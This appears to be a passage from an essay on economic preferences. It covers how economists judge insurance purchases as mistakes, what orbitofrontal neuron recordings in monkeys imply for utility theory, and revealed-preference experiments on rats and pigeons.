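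To apply this standard to a whole society, Ross asks whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A new road that brings some residents $300 each and costs an equal number $200 each passes this test, even if the winners never pay the losers anything. He expects people to bargain over the gains and then adjust their ideas of fairness to the result. He admits that this will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks the losers' original ideas of fairness deserve respect.

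## Insurance buyers whose choices conflict with their estimated preferences

If economists ascribe preferences on the basis of behaviour, it is unclear how anyone could choose wrongly. Suppose Erna buys an expensive policy against a small risk. If her purchase shows that she prefers having the policy to not having it, she has chosen well by definition. Harrison and Ng (2016), in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, point out that by this reasoning no insurance decision could leave anyone worse off.

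Ross and the economist Glenn Harrison address this problem with what they call the quantitative intentional stance. An observer estimates a person's attitude to risk from one set of choices, uses it to predict how the person would respond to an offer of insurance, and compares the prediction with what the person actually did. *Models of Risk Preferences* (Harrison and Ross, 2023) counts choices that match the observer's expectations as gains for the person and those that do not as losses. The observer also needs an explicit model of error, because a typical person's choices are quite inconsistent and noisy. A purchase can then be a mistake when judged by the buyer's own preferences, even if the observer would have bought the policy.

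### What a policy is worth to its buyer

Suppose an observer has concluded from Erna's other choices that the utility of $x to her is √x. She has $100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $84, which would leave her with $16. Without insurance, her expected utility is

0.9 × √100 + 0.1 × √16 = 9.4

Having $88.36 for certain would give Erna the same utility, since 9.4² = 88.36. Economists call this sum the certainty equivalent of the risk. A policy that covers the whole loss for $10 leaves her with a certain $90, which is $1.64 more than the certainty equivalent. This difference is her consumer surplus. The same policy at $13 leaves her with $87, so her surplus is −$1.36.

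Erna's average loss is $8.40, so an insurer would expect to make money at either price. She dislikes risk enough to gain from the policy at any price below $11.64.

### Eighty lotteries and twenty-four insurance offers

Harrison and Ng gave 111 people two tasks. In the first, each person made 80 choices, each between two lotteries with stated odds. In the second, each person had some money, faced a known chance of losing part of it, and accepted or declined full insurance 24 times. The chance of a loss stayed the same, while the premium varied and the loss came in two sizes. Stating the odds largely avoided the problem of the two diners, whose choices could reflect either a preference or a belief.

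They estimated each person's attitude to risk from the lotteries and then calculated the surplus from each insurance decision, as we did for Erna. They found that people gave up a lot of surplus, and that the number of policies sold was a poor guide to whether buyers had gained. This matters because in many studies of insurance in developing countries, researchers judge a product by how many people buy it. If ten people like Erna all bought the $13 policy, it would be a complete success by that measure, although the buyers would have lost $13.60 between them.

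Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2021), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, reanalysed the data and set out the model of error in detail. The chance that somebody picks the better of two options is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/μ))

where d is the difference in expected utility between the options, as a share of the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes, and μ measures how noisy the person's choices are. For Erna the gap is 10 − 4 = 6. Declining the $13 policy gives her 9.4 instead of √87, or about 9.33, so d is about 0.012. If μ is 0.05, she declines only 56 per cent of the time. If the policy cost $30, she would decline 97 per cent of the time.

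The model therefore allows for mistakes, but they become rarer as the loss to the buyer grows. This kind of noise never leads anyone to pick the worse option more than half the time. If Erna bought the $13 policy nine times out of ten, the observer should look for another explanation.

### Who chooses the model

One explanation is that Erna does not treat a 10 per cent chance as 10 per cent. In rank-dependent utility theory, people can be pessimistic or optimistic about known odds, and give a bad outcome more or less weight than its probability. Gao and colleagues turn probabilities into weights with the formula

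ω(p) = exp(−η(−ln p)^φ)

Erna's weight on keeping her $100 is ω(0.9), and her weight on the loss is 1 − ω(0.9). If η and φ are both 1, ω(0.9) is 0.9, as in expected utility theory. If η is 1.54 and φ is still 1, ω(0.9) is about 0.85, so the loss has a weight of about 0.15. The verdicts on her purchases are then quite different, even though her utility function is the same.

| Weight on the loss | Certainty equivalent | Policy at $10 | Policy at $13 |
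|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $94.09 | loses $4.09 | loses $7.09 |
| 10% | $88.36 | gains $1.64 | loses $1.36 |
| 15% | $82.81 | gains $7.19 | gains $4.19 |

A small change in the weight a buyer puts on the loss can change the verdict. Erna should buy at $10 and decline at $13 only if her weight is between about 8.6 and 11.2 per cent.

Harrison and Ng assumed that a person followed expected utility theory unless the lottery choices gave statistically significant evidence that the person weighted probabilities unevenly. The economist Brian Monroe objected that some people might do so but choose too noisily for the test to detect it. Suppose Erna's weight is really 15 per cent and the test misses this. The analyst then sets it at 10 per cent, and records a loss of $1.36 on the $13 policy instead of a gain of $4.19. In Monroe's simulations, the choice of model affected the size of gains and losses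 more than their sign. Harrison and Ross accept the criticism and recommend the rank-dependent model for everyone, unless the analyst has an explicit reason to judge people by expected utility.

That exception gives the analyst a lot of power. If she judges a pessimist by expected utility, the standard no longer comes from the pessimist's behaviour, so she needs an argument that uneven weighting is a fault. Ross (2020), in *Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde, The Mind Under the Axioms*, argues that uneven weighting can be sensible, because someone who knows that data are sparse on the outcomes that would ruin her or make her rich may reasonably prefer a theory that allows it. This is a good defence of a farmer who worries about an unusually severe drought, but it is less convincing for an experimental participant who knows the exact odds.

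The buyer could also help choose the model. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, recount how Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, responded when his own preferences conflicted with his axioms. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. These preferences together break the independence axiom, because the two choices differ only in what an 89 per cent chance shared by both options yields, which is $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second.

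Savage redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets, saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice, and changed one of his preferences to fit his axioms. But he thought each person had to decide such cases by reflection, and someone else might do the same exercise and keep both preferences. It seems reasonable to give Erna a similar chance to reconsider before calling her purchase a mistake.

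### Borrowing information from other people

Harrison and Ng estimated each person's attitude to risk by maximum likelihood, finding the parameter values that make the person's actual choices most probable. For 9 of the 111 people, this method gave no estimate under any of the models they tried. For another 22, it gave none under the most general version of the rank-dependent model. Gao and colleagues instead used a Bayesian method, which gave an estimate for everyone. They estimated how attitudes varied across the whole group, then used this as a starting point for each person and revised it based on that person's 80 choices.

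Some people's estimated preferences changed considerably between the maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimates. One person's maximum likelihood estimate combined a utility function that strongly favours risk with extreme pessimism about probabilities, while the Bayesian estimate combined a slightly cautious utility function with mild pessimism. Both estimates imply the same modest aversion to risk in the lotteries, much as two sets of beliefs and utilities could fit Erna's attitude to promotion and dismissal. Of the 80 people with both estimates, six changed from a risk-favouring utility function to a cautious one, and three changed the other way.

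The estimated gains and losses from insurance choices also changed. Those of more than $5 on a single decision almost disappeared, and people captured a larger share of the available surplus. Some of the worst mistakes attributed to buyers in the earlier analysis therefore seem to have been errors by the economists. Gao and colleagues also found that fewer lotteries were enough. When they used a random 40 of each person's 80 lottery choices, the correlation between the new and old measures of how well people had chosen was 0.90. With 20 choices, it was 0.79.

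The preferences we ascribe to Erna depend partly on how strangers chose. This may seem odd, but Lewis likewise interpreted Karl partly by looking at others of his kind. The strangers' choices matter less the more informative Erna's own are. Even for most of the 31 people for whom maximum likelihood estimation failed, the Bayesian estimates were not close to the group average. But Gao and colleagues warn that the Bayesian method can mislead if the choices are very noisy, or if the group consists of two distinct types and the economist assumes only one.

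They also considered using the estimates to protect people. If, after the twelfth decision, the experimenters had stopped offering insurance to everyone who had lost surplus by then, total surplus would have risen by 108 per cent. Part of that gain may not be a real benefit, because a person who keeps turning down good policies also forgoes surplus, and she is no better off if nobody offers them to her. The rule would also have hurt some people, since one participant lost surplus at first but came out ahead by the end.

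### A rational agent inside the buyer

Infante and colleagues object to a wider practice in behavioural economics of treating inconsistent choices as errors and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. They think this assumes an inner rational agent, trapped inside a psychological shell of inattention, bias and weak will. Economists use psychology to explain how the shell distorts choices, but take for granted that the agent inside has consistent preferences.

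To show why this is a problem, they imagine an ordinary man called Joe who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is nearer the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has perfect information, intelligence, attention and self-control. He knows how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but this may not settle which is better. If he then takes whichever is at the front, he has made no error of reasoning. Removing Joe's errors might therefore reveal no stable preference between cake and fruit.

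Infante and colleagues criticize a statistical method that the economists Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 for professionals who decide on behalf of clients, such as a doctor with an unconscious patient. The doctor uses the patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments to estimate how the patient weights probabilities and losses. She then replaces these weights with the ones that expected utility theory requires and chooses by the corrected preferences. If Erna put a weight of 15 per cent on her loss, an adviser using this method would tell her to decline the $13 policy, although she would gain $4.19 from it by her estimated preferences.

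Harrison and Ross, in *Varieties of Paternalism and the Heterogeneity of Utility Structures*, treat these estimates as Ross treats all preferences, as ascribed from outside rather than found inside the person. Uneven weighting may itself be "virtual", describing how a person's choices vary with the situation rather than a calculation in her head. On this view, a mistake is a choice that does not fit the pattern of the person's other choices. When Tony misdials and ends up at Bella Napoli, his other dinners are enough to make that evening a mistake, and we don't need to assume that an inner self knew better.

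This reply answers the charge of inventing a hidden chooser, at least when the economist does not impose expected utility from outside. It is a weaker answer to the SuperReasoner example, because a person's behaviour may contain more than one pattern. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Infante and colleagues note that we cannot determine from the experiment which figure is the mistake. Similarly, Erna might be consistently bold with lotteries and consistently cautious with insurance. Her insurance purchases would then form a pattern of their own, and calling them mistakes just because they do not match her lottery choices would be arbitrary.

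According to Harrison and Ross, lottery choices are arguably a more direct and less noisy guide to risk attitudes. They add that anyone who evaluates choices while allowing for error has to assume that these attitudes are somewhat stable across contexts. Such evaluation may require that assumption, but this is not evidence that the assumption is true.

In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and used them in seventeen models, including expected utility, to predict twelve insurance choices by each person. All the models predicted poorly, and often did worse than random guessing. But the choices were not random, since they were coherent and somewhat correlated with the measured attitudes. We would expect this if people's insurance choices followed a partly separate pattern. By Dennett's test, a preference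 that predicts insurance choices no better than random guessing has not captured a pattern in them, so an economist has little basis for calling the choices that conflict with it mistakes.

### Mistakes with an identifiable cause

The case for calling a choice a mistake is stronger if we can find out separately what went wrong. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare consequences of the compound risks of index insurance*, attempted this with insurance that pays out according to an index, such as local rainfall, and not according to the buyer's own loss. In one of their offers, a participant had $60, might lose $39, and could buy a policy for $11. If the index matched what happened to her, she would end up with $49. If she suffered the loss but the index did not register it, she would have only $10, which is less than the $21 she would have had without insurance. (If the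 index paid out when she had lost nothing, she would have $88.)

To judge such a policy, a buyer must combine two probabilities. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a loss and the index is right 80 per cent of the time, her chance of ending up with $10 is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. In a separate test, the experimenters asked participants to choose between a simple lottery and a two-stage one, and then between the same simple lottery and a one-stage lottery with the same overall odds as the two-stage one. Anyone whose choice changed had treated equivalent risks differently.

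The 202 students each made 54 insurance decisions, and the experimenters estimated their attitudes to risk from their choices between another 100 pairs of lotteries. The students bought insurance in 59 per cent of cases, although their estimated preferences justified buying in only 50 per cent. This difference understates the number of mistakes if students also turned down policies they should have bought.

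Among students who saw only the two separate probabilities, those who had failed the consistency test bought insurance 70 per cent of the time, and those who had passed bought it 57 per cent of the time. A second group also saw the combined odds as pie charts. These students bought insurance 59 per cent of the time, whether they had passed or failed the test.

Difficulty with two-stage risks passes only part of the test for something that masks a preference. Harrison and colleagues identified it independently by measuring it with lotteries, not with the insurance decisions it was meant to explain. But helping students with it, by showing them the combined odds, hardly restored the predicted choices. The extra purchases disappeared, but the share of decisions that matched these students' estimated preferences rose only from 44 to 49 per cent. Tossing a coin would have matched 50 per cent,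 and random noise would not be expected to push the share below that. So there is good evidence that some students misjudged two-stage risks, but much weaker evidence about which policies each of them should have bought.

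## Monkeys choosing juice and the dispute over brain data

In the insurance studies, economists judged people's purchases by their choices between lotteries, and had little other evidence to use when the two conflicted. Measuring preferences in the brain might settle such conflicts. Neuroscientists have come closest to doing this in monkeys, by recording single neurons while the animals choose between juices. This work is part of neuroeconomics, the study of how brains produce economic choices. Economists disagree about whether it is relevant to economics.

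### An exchange rate for juice

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published an experiment in which monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices by moving their eyes left or right. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded the activity of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain just behind the eyes.

The researchers used the monkeys' choices to work out an exchange rate between the juices. Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple juice, but four drops of apple over one of grape. If it is equally likely to choose one drop of grape or three of apple, then one drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to it.

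Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe the three types of neuron that the experiment identified. Offer-value cells respond to the value of one particular juice on offer, whichever juice the monkey then chooses. Chosen-value cells respond to the value of what it chooses, and chosen-juice cells respond to which juice that is. At an exchange rate of three to one, their activity should follow this pattern, with values in drops of apple juice:

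| On offer | Apple offer value | Grape offer value | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape, 2 apple | 2 | 3 | 3 | grape |
| 1 grape, 6 apple | 6 | 3 | 6 | apple |
| 2 grape, 4 apple | 4 | 6 | 6 | grape |

In the last two rows, the monkey gets different juices in different amounts, but a chosen-value cell should respond equally to both. Neuroeconomists call this shared scale of value a common currency. The three variables explained the neurons' activity better than the alternatives the researchers tried, such as the total value of the two offers or the difference between their values. The side on which a juice appeared did not affect the neurons' responses.

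The best evidence that the neurons respond to the juice's value, and not to sugar or some other feature, comes from comparing sessions with different pairs of juices. The more a monkey's choices favoured one juice over the other, the more the neurons' activity rose with each drop of it, compared with a drop of the other. McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014), in *Correction*, called this by far the most powerful argument against explaining the signals by features of the reward, although they had earlier suggested such an explanation. Neurons that responded to a mixture of features could produce the same result, but only if they weighted the features much as the monkey's choices did, which would come close to tracking value.

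Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later found that neurons tracking the value of one juice responded the same way whatever the alternative was. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the finding with a menu on which steak has the same value whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. Values fixed in this way cannot produce an intransitive cycle like the car buyer's. A chooser could be transitive without such values, but there is some evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to transitivity in people. In a study by Camille and colleagues, patients with orbitofrontal damage made circular choices between foods significantly more often than people without it.

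### Changing choices with an electric current

A neuron's activity could track the value of a juice without affecting the monkey's choice, as a fuel gauge tracks the petrol without moving the car. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested this by stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between juices.

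In one experiment the monkeys saw two offers one after the other, and on about half the trials the researchers applied a strong current during one of them. The current made the monkeys less likely to choose the offer then on the screen, apparently because it disrupted their valuation of that offer. Current applied during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two, also made their choices more erratic.

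Disrupting a brain region can show that it matters without showing what it does. The other experiment tested a more specific prediction, using a weak current that increases neurons' activity. The researchers could not stimulate the neurons for just one juice, because the neurons for both juices are mixed together. Instead, they relied on these neurons' adaptation to the range of values on offer, which resembles the way eyes adapt to bright or dim light.

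Suppose the activity of the neurons for each juice can vary by ten spikes (electrical pulses) per second. If offers in one session range from 0 to 5 units of value for apple juice and from 0 to 10 for grape juice, one extra spike per second corresponds to half a unit of value for apple juice but a whole unit for grape juice. A current that adds one spike per second to both groups of neurons should therefore shift choices towards grape juice. If apple juice had the wider range, the same current should shift choices towards apple juice.

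Choices shifted as predicted in both monkeys. Across sessions, the correlation between the difference in ranges and the shift in choices was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference in ranges accounted for about 28 and 8 per cent of the variation in the shifts. The effect is modest, but it is hard to explain as the current distracting the monkeys or making them more alert, since neither should favour the juice with the wider range. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison of two offers without changing their values.

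Results from rodents are less consistent. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, inactivated the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, having earlier inactivated the lateral part. Neither changed the rats' economic choices. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that without the lateral part, mice chose erratically between juices. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, which lies deeper in the brain. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, concluded that rats use the signals to learn rather than to choose. The experiments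 differed in species, task and part of the region, so they do not refute the findings in monkeys. They do count against the assumption that all animals choose with the same neurons, but Guala and the functionalists did not need that assumption.

### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains normally use values to choose. A value, in their sense, is a number that an option has on a single scale, whatever the alternatives are. They accept that brains may calculate such numbers when necessary, but think that people and animals usually choose without them. Someone looking for a flat, for example, might use the car buyer's shortcut and take the one that wins on most attributes.

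A signal can correlate with value even if nothing has calculated that value. The sites where honeybees might nest differ in about twenty relevant ways. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately, before signalling to the others how good the site is. The signal correlates weakly with the site's quality, but no scout has calculated the site's overall value. The swarm reaches a decision because sites that attract some support go on to attract more.

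Animals could also learn to choose well without learning values. In some learning algorithms, the learner becomes more likely to repeat an action that turned out better than expected, without recording how good each action is. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Hayden and Niv point out that such a learner may end up always choosing the third action, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but these tendencies don't reflect that two drops are better than one. If we removed the last two actions, we would have no grounds for saying that it preferred either of the remaining two until it had learned again.

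People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, apparently because it had been the right choice in its original pair. An economist who saw only these final choices would conclude that the participants preferred occasional punishment to occasional reward.

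Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test for value signals. When a monkey first sees two symbols together, each representing 0.1 ml of juice, its neurons should respond as they do to a single symbol representing 0.2 ml. They knew of no one who had tried this. It is a good test of whether neurons merely respond to familiar pictures, but neurons that tracked juice volume would also pass, so researchers would still need to compare different juices.

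They also raise a problem that no experiment of this kind can solve. To show that neurons track value and not simply preference, researchers would need a case in which the two differ. But they measure value through preferences, so they have no independent way to recognise such a case. This is a serious objection to the hope of correcting people's choices by reading values from their brains. It is a weaker objection to the idea of preference, because Pareto had already persuaded economists to work with only a ranking. If the neurons encoded only which of two juices a monkey prefers, economists could still ascribe that preference to the monkey.

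The stimulation results suggest that value signals influence choices in the juice task. However, monkeys usually train for a long time before such recordings, so we can infer little from the results about how often animals choose by value elsewhere.

Neuroscientists still disagree about what the region does. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes a rival theory that it represents the structure of a task, such as which of two objects currently leads to a reward. This would explain why some of its neurons respond to rules, and why monkeys with damage there can often learn what an object is worth but adapt poorly when the situation changes. But in one task, monkeys with extensive damage tracked a changing strategy as well as healthy monkeys did, although nothing on the screen showed which strategy applied. Some researchers combine the theories and suggest that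 the region updates the values of different situations. Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, still holds that it represents the reward value of things such as tastes and facial expressions.

### The case for mindless economics

Even if neuroscientists agreed about these neurons, economists might not need to care. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, an early version of their 2008 essay, that economic theory makes no claims about the brain, so brain data cannot refute it. An economist who gives a drop of grape juice a utility of 3 and a drop of apple juice a utility of 1 is describing what the monkey will choose. Her description would be just as accurate if no neuron's activity matched these numbers. A commentary on Econlib (2006) compares this argument to dismissing a study of cats that supposedly disproves a theorem about prime numbers. But it also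 complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

Their argument holds for the claim that a monkey's choices so far fit a certain utility function, but it is weaker for predictions about new choices, which depend on what produces the monkey's choices. Suppose one economist thinks the monkey weighs the taste of each juice against its amount, and another thinks it takes the sweeter juice unless the other offer is at least three times as large. Both explanations might fit every choice between grape and apple juice. The economists could still disagree about a third juice that is as sweet as grape but also bitter, and a brain recording might give us a reason to favour one explanation before anyone offers the monkey that juice.

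Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that only the monkey's choice would settle the matter. This would fit their further claim that economists should test theories only against choices, but that claim does not follow from the theories being *about* choices. Dietrich and List point out that archaeologists dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived, so the evidence for a theory need not be the same as its subject. They add that the evidence available to a science usually grows as its instruments improve, and they see no reason for economics to be an exception. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that no general choice procedure could reveal everything in standard economics, which therefore already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices.

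Ross, who is closer to behaviourism than most critics, calls the essay "isolationist bluster" and knows of no prominent economic theorist who fully agreed with it in print. Its narrower point still seems logically right, because neuroscience cannot refute a utility function that only summarises past choices, but few economists want a utility function only for that purpose.

, since a utility function that only summarises past choices is safe from neuroscience, but few economists want only a summary.

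### Predicting choices from a scanner

In 2005, the economist Colin Camerer and two colleagues argued that microeconomics should have foundations in psychology and neuroscience. Camerer later wrote a reply to the essay on mindless economics. He defined economics by its subject, as the study of what influences choices with important consequences for things such as health and wealth. On this definition, brain activity is relevant if it helps to explain or predict those choices. Camerer and his colleagues also compared people to firms. Economists once treated a firm as a black box that turns inputs into products, and later learned a lot by studying the contracts and incentives inside it.

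In 2014, Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Camerer and Antonio Rangel tested whether brain activity recorded while people were not choosing could predict choices. Participants looked at pictures of snacks in a scanner and chose between the snacks afterwards. The researchers related the earlier activity to some of the choices, then used this relationship to predict others, including choices between new snacks and choices by new people. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the method could work.

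This is a good answer to the claim that only choices can be evidence about choices. It could be useful where economists cannot observe the choices that interest them, such as choices about a policy that nobody has yet been offered. But the researchers needed actual choices to interpret the brain activity, and more choices to check their predictions. The method would be riskier for a new policy than for a new snack, because the relationship between brain activity and choice might not carry over.

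### Definition, evidence and shape

Economists could use brain data to define what a preference is, to find out what someone prefers, or to improve a model of the preference's shape. An argument for one of these uses does not necessarily support the others.

The most ambitious use of brain data is to define utility. The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher holds that brains compute a utility of their own, which the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli critically calls "true" utility. Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions*, similarly contrasts value signals in the brain with the merely "as if" utility of economic theory. If the brain does contain a real utility, the economist's utility function might be only an imperfect measurement of it.

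Fumagalli doubts this. Researchers already distinguished decision utility, which represents what people choose, from experienced utility, which is how good the results feel. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions*, finds Fumagalli's argument compelling that a neural utility makes these ideas less definite. Suppose Erna leaves the last apple out of politeness, although she would have enjoyed it, and a scanner shows a strong response in a reward area when she looks at it. The response fits what she would have enjoyed but not what she chose. Before calling it her true preference, we would have to decide which of the two we meant, and we could not decide that from the scan.

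Neuroscientists themselves rely on choices to identify value signals. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai hold that any measure of subjective value requires a trade-off between goods. Still, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded from their recordings that economic choice is essentially between goods rather than actions. Petracca objects that this turns a finding about neurons into a restrictive definition of economic choice. A diner may have to pick up two bottles of wine and read the labels before she knows which she wants, so her actions can be part of forming the preference.

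None of the three middle accounts defines preferences by brain data. Guala ascribes preferences to hiring committees, which have no orbitofrontal cortex. Dietrich and List reject any reduction of preferences to brain processes. Ross holds that any true generalisations about minds are not about brains.

Brain data are more promising as evidence, especially for functionalists, who need to know whether a chooser has separate states that play the roles of belief and preference. Suppose a monkey has learned that one object leads to peanuts and another to raisins, and prefers peanuts. Experimenters let it eat peanuts until it is full, then offer it both objects. Barack explains that healthy monkeys in such experiments typically switch to the object that leads to the other food. Monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex typically do not switch, although they learned the associations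 equally well. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that such damage also leaves basic food preferences intact.

The healthy monkey seems to combine a belief about which food each object leads to with a ranking of foods that has just changed. The monkey with brain damage seems to have lost the connection between the two. For a functionalist, this is better evidence than a neuron whose activity correlates with value, because it concerns how the states work together. Researchers who take measurements inside language models would need the same kind of evidence.

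The way neurons adapt to a range of values is a useful example for the shape of preferences. A random fluctuation of one spike per second corresponded to half a unit of apple juice but a whole unit of grape juice, because the grape offers had the wider range. If human neurons work similarly, people should make larger mistakes when the values at stake vary more widely. The model of error that Gao and colleagues applied to insurance buyers also predicts this, because it scales differences between options by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. It matches the neurons only roughly, since the monkeys' neurons seemed to need at least ten to twenty trials to adapt fully, while the model adjusts at once. Still, the neural data could help an economist choose between models of error that fit the same choices equally well. Guala can welcome this use of the data, since the neurons are part of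 the preference's causal basis, as is the psychology behind prospect theory.

In 2008 Ross distinguished two kinds of neuroeconomics, of which he accepts only the first. In "neurocellular economics", researchers use economic models to interpret what parts of the brain do, for example by treating groups of neurons as agents with limited resources. Ross finds this reasonable because a brain, like a market, processes information in many places with little central control. In the second kind, researchers repeat the experiments of behavioural economics in a scanner, often in the hope of rebuilding economics on psychology, which Ross opposes. On his view, a utility function that predicts what a group of neurons does describes that group, not the monkey. The monkey is a different agent, and its preferences need not match those of the neurons, just as the household's need not match Vince's or Margie's.

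The stimulation experiments fit Guala's account better than Ross's in one respect. Ross looks for the causes of variation in behaviour mostly in the environment, but the current changed the monkeys' choices even though they faced the same kinds of offers. Ross could reply that the stimulation was artificial, and that most of the variation in monkeys' choices may still come from their surroundings.

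## Economic choice experiments on rats, crabs and capuchin monkeys

Economists began inferring animals' preferences from choices alone in the 1970s, long before neuroscientists recorded the neurons of monkeys choosing juice. They gave an animal a limited budget, changed the prices and recorded what it bought. In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975) found that animals consumed more of a good when its price fell and less when its price rose.

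In *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, Kagel and Battalio (1980) give practical reasons for studying animals. By their conservative estimate, comparable experiments on people cost at least four times as much, and experimenters can control an animal's diet and history in ways that would be unethical with people. They also answer the objection that only humans calculate what is best for them. Economic theory doesn't require calculation, and Samuelson had pointed out that physicists can describe a particle's path as minimising some quantity, although the particle has no purposes. This is a fair reply, but since particles have no preferences, it also means that a good mathematical fit is not enough to ascribe preferences to a rat.

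### A rat's budget line

In Kagel and Battalio's best-known experiments, a rat could press one lever for root beer and another for Collins mix, a non-alcoholic, lemon-flavoured cocktail mixer. The rat's budget was the number of presses it could make in a session, and the price of a drink was the number of presses per serving.

In *Experimenting to Demonstrate the Law of Demand*, Maloney (2004) explains the method with simple numbers. A rat has 60 presses. Root beer costs ten presses a cup and Collins mix costs five, and the rat buys four cups of each. The experimenter then halves the price of root beer. If the rat still had 60 presses, it might buy more root beer either because root beer is cheaper or because the rat is now richer. The experimenter therefore cuts the budget to 40 presses, just enough for the original four cups of each. Economists call this an income-compensated price change.

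| Cups of root beer | Most cups of Collins mix, first budget | Most cups of Collins mix, second budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | out of reach | 0 |

Each budget gives a straight line on a graph, and the two lines cross at four cups of each drink. Suppose the rat responds to the second budget by buying three cups of root beer and five of Collins mix. It could have bought these under the first budget, with five presses to spare, but chose four of each. Rejecting four of each now, when it could still buy them, breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. Buying five cups of root beer and three of Collins mix would be consistent with the axiom, because these would have taken 65 presses under the first budget, more than the rat had. Maloney's rat buys five and three. When the experimenter restores the budget to 60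 presses but keeps the lower price, the rat buys six of each.

(Experimenters usually charged one press per cup and changed the size of the cup, because the animals then responded to new prices faster.)

In *Demand curves for animal consumers*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues report that animals' demand falls as the price rises, whether or not the animals are compensated for the increase. Kagel and Battalio also tested the weak axiom on four pigeons that worked for food. They gave each bird half its usual earnings for free and halved its wage, so that it could eat as much as before by working as much as before. All four birds worked less, as the axiom requires. In other tests, the results became unstable at the highest wage.

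### Ruling out simpler habits

Like Becker's random shoppers, a rat could buy more of what became cheaper without having any preferences. A rat that pressed the levers at random would make about 30 of its first 60 presses for root beer and get three cups. With the second budget, it would make about 20 presses for root beer and get four cups. A rat with a fixed habit of making two-thirds of its presses on the root beer lever would imitate Maloney's rat even more closely, going from exactly four cups to just over five.

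Experimenters can rule out such habits by checking whether the animal divides its presses differently when the drop sizes and budget change. In *The Effects of Price Changes on Alcohol Consumption in Alcohol-Experienced Rats*, Sarbaum, Polachek and Spear (1999) gave rats a budget of 80 presses to divide between two flavoured sugar solutions. One rat made 12 per cent of its presses for the cherry solution and the rest for grape. The experimenters then doubled the size of the cherry drops and cut the budget to 76 presses to compensate. The rat then made 58 per cent of its presses for cherry, which a fixed habit cannot explain.

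In a second daily session, the same rat chose between an orange solution and a strawberry solution containing alcohol, which it was used to drinking. The experimenters doubled the orange drops and again cut the budget from 80 to 76 presses. The share of presses for orange rose only from 13 to 18 per cent. The price change was the same in both sessions, so the rat's response must have depended on what it was drinking. Only a few rats took part, but Sarbaum and colleagues found that rats used to alcohol generally responded less to its price than to the price of other drinks.

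*A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025) describes experiments by Beasley and colleagues in which rats could divide a budget of, for example, 360 lever presses between cocaine and short periods of safety from electric shocks. One rat took the two in nearly constant proportions even though their relative price in presses changed fourfold. To do this, it had to use more of its presses on whichever had risen in relative price, which is the opposite of a habit of pressing more on whichever lever gives better value. Economists call goods chosen this way complements, and pasta and pasta sauce are another example. Rats that chose between heroin and safety switched towards the option with the lower price, which makes those goods partial substitutes.

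A ranking of *combinations* of goods can explain both patterns, which a single rule about levers cannot. But if economists can describe two goods as substitutes, complements or neither after seeing the results, the description explains little until it predicts what the rat will buy at new prices.

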